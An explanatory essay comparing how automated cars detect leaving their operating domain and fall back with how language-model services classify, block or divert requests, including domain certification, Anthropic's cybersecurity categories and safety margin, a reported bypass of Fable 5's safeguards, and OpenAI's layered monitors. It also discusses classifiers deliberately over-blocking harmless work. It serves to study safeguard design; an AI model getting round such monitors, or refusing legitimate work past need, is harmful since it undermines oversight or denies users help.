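# Detecting domain exit and falling back safely: language models compared with automated driving

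## Leaving the operating domain: the driving procedure and its language-model counterparts

An automated car drives itself only under conditions that its manufacturer has stated in advance, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Nobody has shown that it drives safely outside those conditions, so there it must hand over to a person or stop. The moment it leaves the stated conditions is a domain exit, and whatever it does in place of normal driving is a fallback. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chat services and coding assistants, do something similar. They serve most requests, try to detect the ones they should not serve, and handle those in some other way, most familiarly by refusing. Automated driving has a more exact vocabulary for this, along with standards, approval rules and, since June 2026, a text agreed at the United Nations.

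A car whose driving system is approved for dry motorways is travelling in the middle lane when heavy rain begins. Within a minute it is operating in conditions it was not designed for, although the road and traffic are the same and no part has broken.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation and related terms. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote its definitions clause by clause in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together carry out the whole driving task for as long as the trip requires. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions a given system is designed for. It can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or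 traffic features that must be present or absent. J3016 calls for a fallback in two cases, when a failure affects driving performance and when the system leaves its ODD.

A fallback usually ends in the *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition. Brettin and colleagues draw on other texts for this term, including a legal definition that refers to stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". They avoid that phrase themselves, for reasons discussed below.

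J3016 also sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself. Level 5 works the same way but has no ODD limits, so domain exits are a problem for Levels 3 and 4.

### From the first rain to the restart

The procedure begins with monitoring, long before the rain starts. Engineers once treated the operational design domain (ODD) mainly as a description attached to a finished product. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how research has turned it into an input for the running system. The system compares current conditions with the permitted ones and can start limiting its driving before its normal performance becomes unsafe.

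*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) shows most clearly what a designer has to prove about such monitoring, using the safety argument for automated trucks running between freight hubs. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. This rests on three narrower claims: the system classifies each condition correctly, such as how wet the road is; it compares the observed conditions with what its ODD permits and declares an exit when they do not match; and the declaration triggers the manoeuvre. Each can fail separately. A sensor may misjudge the rain, the comparison may go wrong even when the reading is right, or a correct alarm may fail to trigger the manoeuvre. The paper also calls for counting how many triggered manoeuvres ended in a minimal risk condition. Some monitors are trained models with their own error rates, which makes the first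 two claims harder to support. The paper treats ODD exits as inevitable for any vehicle in open traffic. Preventing them remains a core aim of development, but a design also needs a response to exits it cannot prevent, such as those caused by a cloudburst.

Whether the cloudburst counts as an exit depends on how the manufacturer defined the ODD. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and sorted them into driving failures within the ODD, arrival at its limits, and events that the design never considered. They put local heavy rain, fog banks and flash ice in the first group, as changes in conditions within the domain that the car can no longer handle. For a car approved only for dry roads, the same rain belongs in the second group. Brettin and colleagues point out that J3016 also allows a system to operate briefly outside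 its ODD after a rapid change, such as bad weather or hidden lane markings, and such a period need not count as an ODD exit. Even for a condition as visible as rain, the designer therefore has to specify how much is allowed, for how long, and where it is measured.

The next step is to predict the exit, and the earlier the system does this, the more choices it has. A car's map can show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, but a storm may come with much less notice. ISO 34503, the international standard on describing ODDs, uses the term "ODD border" for the combination of attributes at which the domain ends. When the system reaches this border, it must start either a minimal risk manoeuvre or a handover to a person who is ready to drive.

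A Level 3 system first prompts the person to take over, ideally early enough for someone who was reading to understand what is happening on the road. If nobody responds, the system has to act anyway. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires it to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre in that case. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the standard as published on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

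A Level 4 car performs the manoeuvre without first requesting that a human take over. The appropriate manoeuvre depends on the vehicle and the problem. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, gives two examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) is damaged might stop where it is.

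A third possibility is to call a remote operator, but the connection can fail while the car depends on it. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls an operator in a control room to guide it through. Halfway through the site, the radio link degrades and the operator can no longer steer the car properly. The automated system cannot be relied on to stop the car safely either, because it was not built for those conditions. The car is then in what they call an undefined state, in which it might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose that a vehicle, whether controlled by a computer or a remote driver, should operate only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition, if necessary with a separate system built only for that purpose. The car in the rain has a milder form of the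 same problem, since it must cross a lane to the shoulder in the same weather that triggered the fallback.

The vehicle then stops. ISO 23793-1, the first part of an international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. A draft second part sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the shoulder stop.

The rules cover the restart in much less detail. Approval in the European Union follows the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As Kröger and Brettin quote it, the regulation lets a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1:2024 is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system first. Under German rules, a remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the car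 proposes for its return and accepts one. Swiss rules require a driver on the spot to move the car if the system cannot leave the stop by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification of the restart in any of these texts, and none at all for a car that must be removed from the road because its fault persists.

Their treatment of rain shows how much is missing. Suppose the car has stopped on a motorway shoulder because of rain, and the rain ends. The car works and is back inside its operational design domain, but the operator still has to judge whether merging from a standstill into fast traffic is riskier than staying put, and may reasonably decide to leave the car where it is.

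### Minimal risk and safe

Brettin and colleagues distinguish minimal risk, which is relative to the alternatives available at the time, from safety, which is relative to a threshold. They take the distinction from a taxonomy of fault tolerance by Stolte and colleagues, who define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk and observe that the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed that threshold. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway at night may be the least bad option available to a car, but few people would call it safe.

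Kröger and Brettin consider this point from the operator's position. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane because of a fault might be able to reach the shoulder. But the link to the operator could drop during the attempt, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, and traffic that has got used to a stationary obstacle may not expect it to move. Sometimes staying and moving both carry an unacceptable risk, and the operator must still choose one. An acceptable stop on the shoulder may also become unacceptable as the traffic around it changes. Kröger and Brettin therefore doubt that a car should perform a manoeuvre if nobody can resolve the state in which it would end. They conclude that the ODD should perhaps exclude any road on which no acceptable stop exists, even if the system drives there perfectly well.

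The definitions have become weaker over time. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, said that the likelihood of a collision in this state is "minimised". The June 2020 version says only that the vehicle stops "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", which could describe almost any stop.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016 uses the term in two senses, and he proposes a name for each. The *attainable* condition is the best state that this particular system can reach, given limits in the driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the state that a vehicle in that place ought to reach, allowing for the same limits except those of the driving system.

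If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same holds when a blizzard closes a narrow road to everyone. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the next lane, a stop in the lane may again be the best it can manage. But the vehicle is otherwise sound and could have reached the shoulder, so the expected condition was a stop there, and the driving system has failed to achieve it. By the same test, the system also fails if it stops in the lane because rain has blinded its cameras while the human drivers around it carry on.

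Smith insists on the distinction partly for a logical reason. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then every system that can stop always achieves it. A car that can only halt in its own lane would count as Level 4, and no system would count as Level 3, whose usual example is a car that stops when its driver fails to respond but cannot reliably reach the shoulder. The expected condition sets a minimum requirement, which is a stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. Smith concedes the proposal has a drawback, because someone must decide where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins, and it is not obvious which of the two a brake actuator belongs to. The expected condition is still the better standard for an assessor, because a poor design does not lower it.

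Years earlier, Smith had also proposed a ranking of stopping places that ran from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Gyllenhammar, Brännström, Johansson and colleagues (2021) reach a similar idea through safety assurance in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. A manufacturer uses the ODD to limit what it has to prove, since the system need be safe only inside it. That proof holds only if the system has ways of staying inside. The minimal risk condition is one of them, because a car that stops before the limit never drives beyond it. But systems degrade in many ways, and a single prescribed stop cannot suit them all. A car that has lost one of two redundant sensors can drive to the next exit, whereas a car that can no longer detect its surroundings has to stop at once. Gyllenhammar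 and colleagues therefore call for a hierarchy of conditions, which Kröger and Brettin describe as ordered by how restrictive each one is.

According to the same account, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by how often the manoeuvre occurs, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly somebody resolves it. These factors roughly multiply, so a two-minute stop in a live lane that happens very rarely may add less danger over a year than an hour-long shoulder stop that happens daily. A fallback that looks harmless in a single instance can therefore be a poor one across a fleet, and its safety depends partly on how often alarms trigger it.

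The hierarchy can also begin with driving on under narrower limits instead of stopping. Kröger and Brettin report two proposals for this. One defines a "restricted ODD" for a vehicle with reduced capabilities, and the other defines small additional domains for infrequent conditions, such as slower driving when it freezes. With such limits, the car in the rain might have slowed down and driven on to the next exit.

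### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two texts on automated driving systems with the same technical requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the texts fall under different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members write the rules into their own law. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

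Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that they had six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the draft will count as adopted and take effect the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the texts, also told reporters to expect it in January.

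The rules divide driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a person to take over on request, and an ADSF-2 feature does not. For the first class, AUTOCRYPT reports, the system must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If no such person is available, or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*. Early draft guidance suggested that the two classes might meet different standards at that point. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, was meant to correct this by requiring features of both classes to aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and in compliance with traffic rules after an ODD exit.

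GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation that the requirements establish when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but specify neither the process for reaching it nor the end state. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Their examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. These cover most of the options in Smith's ranking, but the drafters do not rank them.

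The gap also affects what regulators will learn. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition that it needed. In a companion proposal, *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the regulation does not require such a report when the vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe stop location. A stop on a blind bend could therefore be recorded as a successful fallback.

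Other parts of the rules may cover such a case. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and monitor performance on the road, as UN News (2026) reports. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* describe a deliberate choice to rely more on these requirements, and on the manufacturer's safety case (its structured argument that the system is safe), than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft guidance also lets assessors test the vehicle inside its ODD, at the boundary and beyond it. Manufacturers must therefore justify the quality of the stop, and much will depend on how rigorously assessors examine it.

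The last amendments before the vote were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the annexes. The summaries of the drafting papers on GlobalAutoRegs record the substitution but include no reason for it. The most likely reason is that "minimal" implies that no less risky state was available, which no manufacturer can prove for every roadside, while "mitigated" implies only that the system reduced the risk. That would match the weakening of the British definition six years earlier.

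### The same steps in a language-model service

A language-model service broadly follows the driving procedure. Its provider states which requests the model should not serve, such as help with building a weapon. A *safety classifier*, an automated model that checks requests or answers, flags those in a restricted category. This flag corresponds to detecting that a vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD). Five fallbacks are in use. The model can refuse the request or answer without the dangerous detail. The service can pass the request to a less capable model, a human reviewer can examine the case, or the provider can restrict or suspend the user's account.

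The classifier's task is difficult because much knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A request to explain how an intruder would exploit a certain software flaw reads the same whether it comes from the administrator who must repair the flaw or from an intruder. The provider has to guess the purpose from the wording, the earlier conversation or the account's history, and this guess is called *inferred intent*. If the guess is wrong and the classifier flags the administrator's request, the result is a *false positive*.

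A user's purpose is harder to verify than rain because no instrument can measure it. An engineer can count a car's rain-sensor errors by comparing the sensor with a gauge, but a provider that refuses the administrator will usually never learn who was asking, so it cannot easily count its own errors. Deciding when to restart is also harder. European rules let a car leave its stop once someone has confirmed that the cause is gone, and for rain, looking at the sky is mostly enough. A reviewer who considers lifting a suspension has only more evidence about a person, some of it supplied by that person.

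## Stating where a language-model service's domain ends

Sensors can measure the conditions that make up a car's operational design domain (ODD). A language-model provider can define the service's domain by the subject of the request, the content of the answer, or the purpose and authority of the person asking. This choice determines what a runtime monitor has to read. It matters because runtime checks around any unreliable component depend on requirements defined well enough to show when the system has entered an error state (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

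### What a monitor can observe

A bank's assistant might answer questions about accounts and decline everything else. When the boundary is set by subject, as it is here, the monitor can check the whole request before the model starts to answer, but it is hard to decide where a subject ends. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models trained in a single speciality, gives the example of Timoshenko beam analysis, a method of calculating how beams deform. No clear line separates it from general structural mechanics, and a question can belong partly to both.

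Instructions alone also do a poor job of keeping a model on its subject. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a specific purpose and scored how well they accepted requests within that purpose and refused others. The best, a Mistral model, scored 79.96%, and Llama-3 scored 23.84%. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a limited guide to how current models would do, but they are still a good reason to test a subject boundary.

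A boundary on content needs a monitor after the model that checks each answer before the user sees it. This removes some of the guesswork of judging the request alone, since a vague request may lead to a harmless answer or a dangerous one. But the monitor must wait for at least part of the answer, and an answer can be misleading without its question.

The text of a request does not establish the user's purpose or authority. A user can state a purpose, but a false statement reads the same as a true one, so the monitor has to infer intent. Authority is a little easier to check, because the provider could ask in advance for a document such as a contract to test a company's network. Designers of automated cars do not have this problem, because a car's ODD does not depend on why the passenger wants to travel.

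### Certifying a narrow service

The provider of a service with one job, such as a health-advice chatbot, can define the boundary by content and attach a mathematical guarantee to it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call this domain certification in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They separate the target domain from all other possible text, then mark off a forbidden set, F, within that other text that the deployer wants to guard against.

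Choosing F takes judgement. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an adversary would want the text and whether it could harm users, the deployer or anyone else. For a medical chatbot, advice on tax fraud belongs in F, while a sentence about the blue sky is off topic but can be left out of F. A deployer might also forbid harmless text, such as a love poem, to avoid paying for the computing.

The guarantee begins with an *atomic certificate*, which concerns one particular answer, y. Whatever prompt x a user writes, the probability that the model L produces y stays at or below a ceiling:

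L(y | x) ≤ ε_y, for every x

A *domain certificate* sets a single upper limit, ε, on the probability that the model gives any particular answer in F, a set of out-of-domain answers. The limit holds for every prompt x, including prompts that attackers have not invented yet, which ordinary testing cannot cover.

The ceiling holds for each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues do not calculate the probability of producing any forbidden answer, because the set F is too large to sum over and too hard to describe exactly. In practice they certify against a finite sample of off-topic texts. In their example, a service handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and its deployer can tolerate one answer from that sample per year. The service would need an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Strictly, this arithmetic applies to a single given answer. If the sample holds a thousand, the guaranteed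 ceiling on their total is a thousand times higher.

Their method, VALID, obtains the bound by pairing the capable model L with a *guide model*, G. The guide is small and has learned only from text inside the domain, so it assigns very low probability to anything off topic. L proposes an answer, and the system accepts it only if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

N is the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, and k is a threshold the deployer sets. If the answer fails the test, L generates another, up to T times. If none passes, the system abstains.

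The bound follows from rearranging the test. An answer can pass only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts the chances add up to no more than T times that amount, so for the combined system, M:

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt has dropped out of the right-hand side. G never receives it, so nothing that a user writes can raise the ceiling.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a model L that gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it is not. The ratios of L's probability to the guide's are 2 and 10 per token, with base-2 logarithms of 1 and about 3.3, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts the in-domain answer and rejects the off-topic one. With a single attempt, the ceiling on the probability of a ten-token off-topic answer is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, under any prompt. For an in-domain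 answer of the same length, the ceiling is about 10⁻⁷, far above the 10⁻¹⁰ that L assigns, so it does not restrict that answer.

They tested the method on Shakespeare, computer-science news and medical questions. In the medical version, the guide had 184 million parameters and L had 8 billion, and general-knowledge questions represented F. Used only as a detector, at the best threshold, the method rejected 99% of off-topic samples and 1% of medical ones. To certify at ε = 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt, it had to reject 15% of legitimate medical samples, and the score on PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At 10⁻¹⁰ the score fell to 47.7%. The service with ten requests a second, which needs 10⁻⁹, would score between those last two figures.

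The guarantee is strong because the guide does not see the prompt, but this is also its main weakness. A certified tax chatbot might answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a good answer to a question about tax returns. The guide also has a limited ability to process meaning, and may not distinguish two similar sentences that contradict each other. The method can therefore keep a chatbot on topic without ensuring that its advice is sound.

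The certificate does not account for the user's purpose, because its formula has no term for the user. Suppose a hospital pharmacist and a would-be poisoner both ask the medical chatbot what dose of a drug is dangerous. The answer is inside the domain, and the certificate places the same limit on giving it to either of them. The deployer of a narrow service can at least leave out most dangerous subjects, but the deployer of a general assistant meant to help with chemistry, medicine and programming has much less room to do so.

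### An operational design domain for AI

Heidy Khlaaf (2023), writing for the security company Trail of Bits, made an early proposal for stating the domain of such general systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* adapted the ODD from automated driving. Auditors at the time were examining general properties of models such as GPT-3 without specifying where anyone would use them. Khlaaf argued that the number of possible applications made such evaluation intractable. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

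Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five headings: the application, the users and other people involved, the *vector* (the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets. An assessor works through combinations of these and records the hazards. One sample entry describes a skin-cancer classifier trained on unrepresentative images, which may miss cancer on darker skin. A general model needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

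The proposal was a tool for planning and audit, and a monitor could not apply it to a single request. It lists users by role, such as end user or data labeller, but not by what they intend or are authorised to do. The term "operational design domain" has since spread. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses it for AI systems in general and accepts that nobody can list every situation a system might meet. Instead of listing situations, designers increasingly describe the domain with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things in it and how they relate.

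Khlaaf wanted developers to begin with the uses they had assessed. Providers of general assistants can instead serve requests by default and list the exceptions. The cybersecurity rules for Claude Fable 5 are a detailed example.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It provided Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In a later post about Fable 5's safety classifiers, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

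| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
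| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first category sets a boundary by subject. Anthropic blocks an activity, regardless of who asks, if it benefits attackers far more than defenders, is overtly criminal, or could do very great harm. The block applies to defenders too, although the company concedes that they regularly use some of these techniques, including ways of evading detection software.

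For high-risk dual-use requests, the subject no longer separates the good from the bad. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems as an intruder would. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that processes only the request cannot check the tester's contract, so Anthropic expects to block the whole category until it can limit access to people it has reason to trust, for instance through verification. Although the boundary is meant to depend on authority, in practice it depends on subject, so it blocks authorized testers along with intruders. It also blocks an administrator who asks for a working exploit to check a repair.

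Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift" searches for software flaws, meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It does not want to block flaw-finding in general, because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. The boundary therefore shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 stays the same, whereas a car's rain limit does not depend on what other manufacturers sell. The request alone may not show whether a search is high-uplift, since nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before looking for it. A monitor that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate what rival models can do.

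### The safety margin

These categories describe what Anthropic intends. The classifiers make mistakes in applying them, so the company adds a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a request must look "very clearly safe" to get through. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign work, and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

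Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how harmful they look. An intruder's carefully worded request scores 40, and an administrator's blunt question about a flaw in a login page scores 45. If the service blocks only requests that score above 50, it helps both people. If it widens what it blocks by lowering the threshold to 30, it stops the intruder but also blocks the administrator, which is a false positive. Because the administrator's request scores higher, no threshold can stop the intruder and still serve the administrator.

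Widening the margin therefore reduces missed harm but adds false positives, and it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reducing both errors takes a better classifier or information from outside the text, such as who is asking. The right width depends on how much harm each error does. In cybersecurity, false positives can also make systems less safe, because a flaw may stay open when the service refuses the person trying to close it. Anthropic accepted more false positives so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

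The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier, much as a car that slows before the limit of its ODD has room for a late reaction. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is likely to be something the company blocked out of caution. A successful bypass therefore does not by itself prove that the model gave dangerous help. Anthropic and the US government soon disagreed about such a case.

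### A boundary on nationality

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic held that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that was inside the safety margin and that weaker models could also do. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the method as making a cyber weapon operable.

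In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) lists three things such an order could control: the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Controlling the weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Controlling outputs would have restricted content. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog observes that the letter mentioned no individual outputs and required a licence for the models themselves. The boundary therefore depended on who was using the model. Rozenshtein thought a blanket ban would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

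The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary from a US policy institute, explains that an account comes with an email address, an IP address and a registration form that does not ask for nationality. An IP address is at best a clue to location, which people can disguise, and a foreign engineer in San Francisco has a local one. Checking everybody at login would not have been enough either, because the person whose nationality matters may never log in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic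 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also arrive through other companies' internal tools and autonomous agents.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running. Every American user was in effect a false positive. A safety margin works when the monitor has some information about the attribute, even if it is unreliable. Here the monitor had almost none, so the margin had to cover all users. Similarly, a car approved only for dry roads would have to stay parked if it could not detect rain.

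Nationality is still easier to verify than purpose, because no document shows what somebody will do with an answer. A passport normally proves nationality, and a provider with enough time could collect passports before opening accounts.

The government's first concession moved the boundary to something Anthropic could check. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions regained access. A provider can look up an organisation on a list before granting access, and Anthropic no longer had to consider the nationality of each employee. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which had been available to hundreds of millions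 of people, too many to list in an annex.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and diverts the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The text of a request again determined whether it fell within the service's domain, and more ordinary programming questions now fell outside it. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase when it announced the return.

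## Detecting an exit, and how often the alarm is right

A manufacturer or provider that has stated a boundary still needs a monitor to detect when the system leaves it. The monitor can miss an exit, or it can raise an alarm when there is none. Engineers can try to measure how often each error happens, but the share of alarms that are right also depends on how common exits are. Malicious requests, for example, are probably a tiny fraction of what people send to a language model.

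### Learning to predict a car's exit

The simplest monitor checks a list of conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses an operational design domain (ODD) as a set of true-or-false statements about measurable attributes. In one example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. When any of them becomes false, the car has left its ODD.

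A list is enough when engineers know the limits and the car can measure them, but with a neural network that steers well in most light and badly in some, nobody knows in advance which combinations of sun, rain and road will cause errors. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, therefore learn the monitor from examples. They define the ODD of a trained component as the conditions in which using it does not endanger the vehicle. Their monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the vehicle is about to leave those conditions, without access to the component's inner workings. After training a first version, they look for cases it gets wrong and use them to train a better one.

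*Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (Torfah, Joshi, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a later case study, shows the procedure in more detail. In a driving simulator, a neural network estimates from camera images how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers accordingly. The network was trained on 99,000 images that covered only a limited range of weather and times of day. For each monitor, the researchers ran 50 simulated drives of 500 time steps, with random weather, times of day and lanes. They recorded signals such as rain, cloud, sun angle, radar readings and steering commands, cut the recordings into 15-step windows, and labelled each window by whether the car left its lane or hit something 10 steps later. An algorithm used the labelled windows to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals that leads to a prediction.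 When the tree predicts trouble, a safe controller takes over the steering.

The ten-step gap is the prediction horizon, which provides the warning time. If the labels had marked the moment of the accident, the monitor would have learned to recognise accidents only as they happened, too late to prevent them. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. One second of warning may be enough to start braking, but not to hand control to the driver. But a longer horizon leaves more time for the road and traffic to change after the prediction, so earlier warnings will usually be wrong more often.

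Some errors are unavoidable, because different situations can produce the same signals. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, give the example of the true distance to another vehicle, which a car cannot observe directly and has to infer from sensor data. A strict monitor would raise an alarm whenever any situation that fits the signals could end badly, and it would reject most driving. Torfah and colleagues look instead for the monitor with the lowest weighted total of errors:

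rate of false alarms + w × rate of missed exits

The designer chooses the weight, w. Setting w = 10 means accepting up to ten extra false alarms to avoid one missed exit.

Unsafe runs are also much rarer than safe ones, so the training data contains few of them. If one run in a thousand ends badly, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but misses every unsafe run. Nesterini and colleagues designed their learning method for such data. It produces short logical formulas, which an engineer can check more easily than the earlier decision trees with hundreds of nodes.

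A single tree may also perform poorly because its training simulations were, by chance, unrepresentative. Torfah and colleagues trained 100 trees and had groups of them vote. They proved an upper limit on the expected error of the majority vote. This limit falls as the group grows if each tree is trained on independently drawn data, but it stays above twice the error of the best tree of that kind, however large the group. Voting reduces the effect of unrepresentative simulations but can't supply information missing from the signals.

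The experiment also made the fallback's task easier than it would be in practice, because the simulator gave the safe controller the car's exact lane position, which no real car has.

### One request through a language-model service

Suppose the administrator has repaired the flawed login page and asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to write a working exploit for the old flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's reports on each model's tests and safeguards, describe the checks that apply to such a request.

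The service can check the prompt before the model answers. A topical classifier tests whether a message concerns either cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. It does not have to decide whether the message is dangerous, so it can be quick enough to run on every conversation. The administrator's prompt is plainly about cybersecurity, so the service examines it more closely. The model may also refuse at this point because of its training.

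If the model begins to answer, activation classifiers may monitor its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces text. When they detect a pattern indicating that harmful content may be coming, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases and trains the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. These classifiers are the closest equivalent to the car's predictive monitor, since they respond to what the model may be about to write.

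Anything that a topical classifier flags goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model trained to work out which category of threat an answer belongs to, if any, and to block high-risk answers. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a benchmark of commercial supervision products, gives some outside support for using a language model at this stage. It found that the products performed poorly and that a general-purpose frontier model did significantly better when simply asked to monitor the inputs. But frontier models often answered questions that they had themselves flagged as harmful. The safety argument for automated trucks has a separate claim for this kind of failure, in which a correct alarm does not trigger the manoeuvre.

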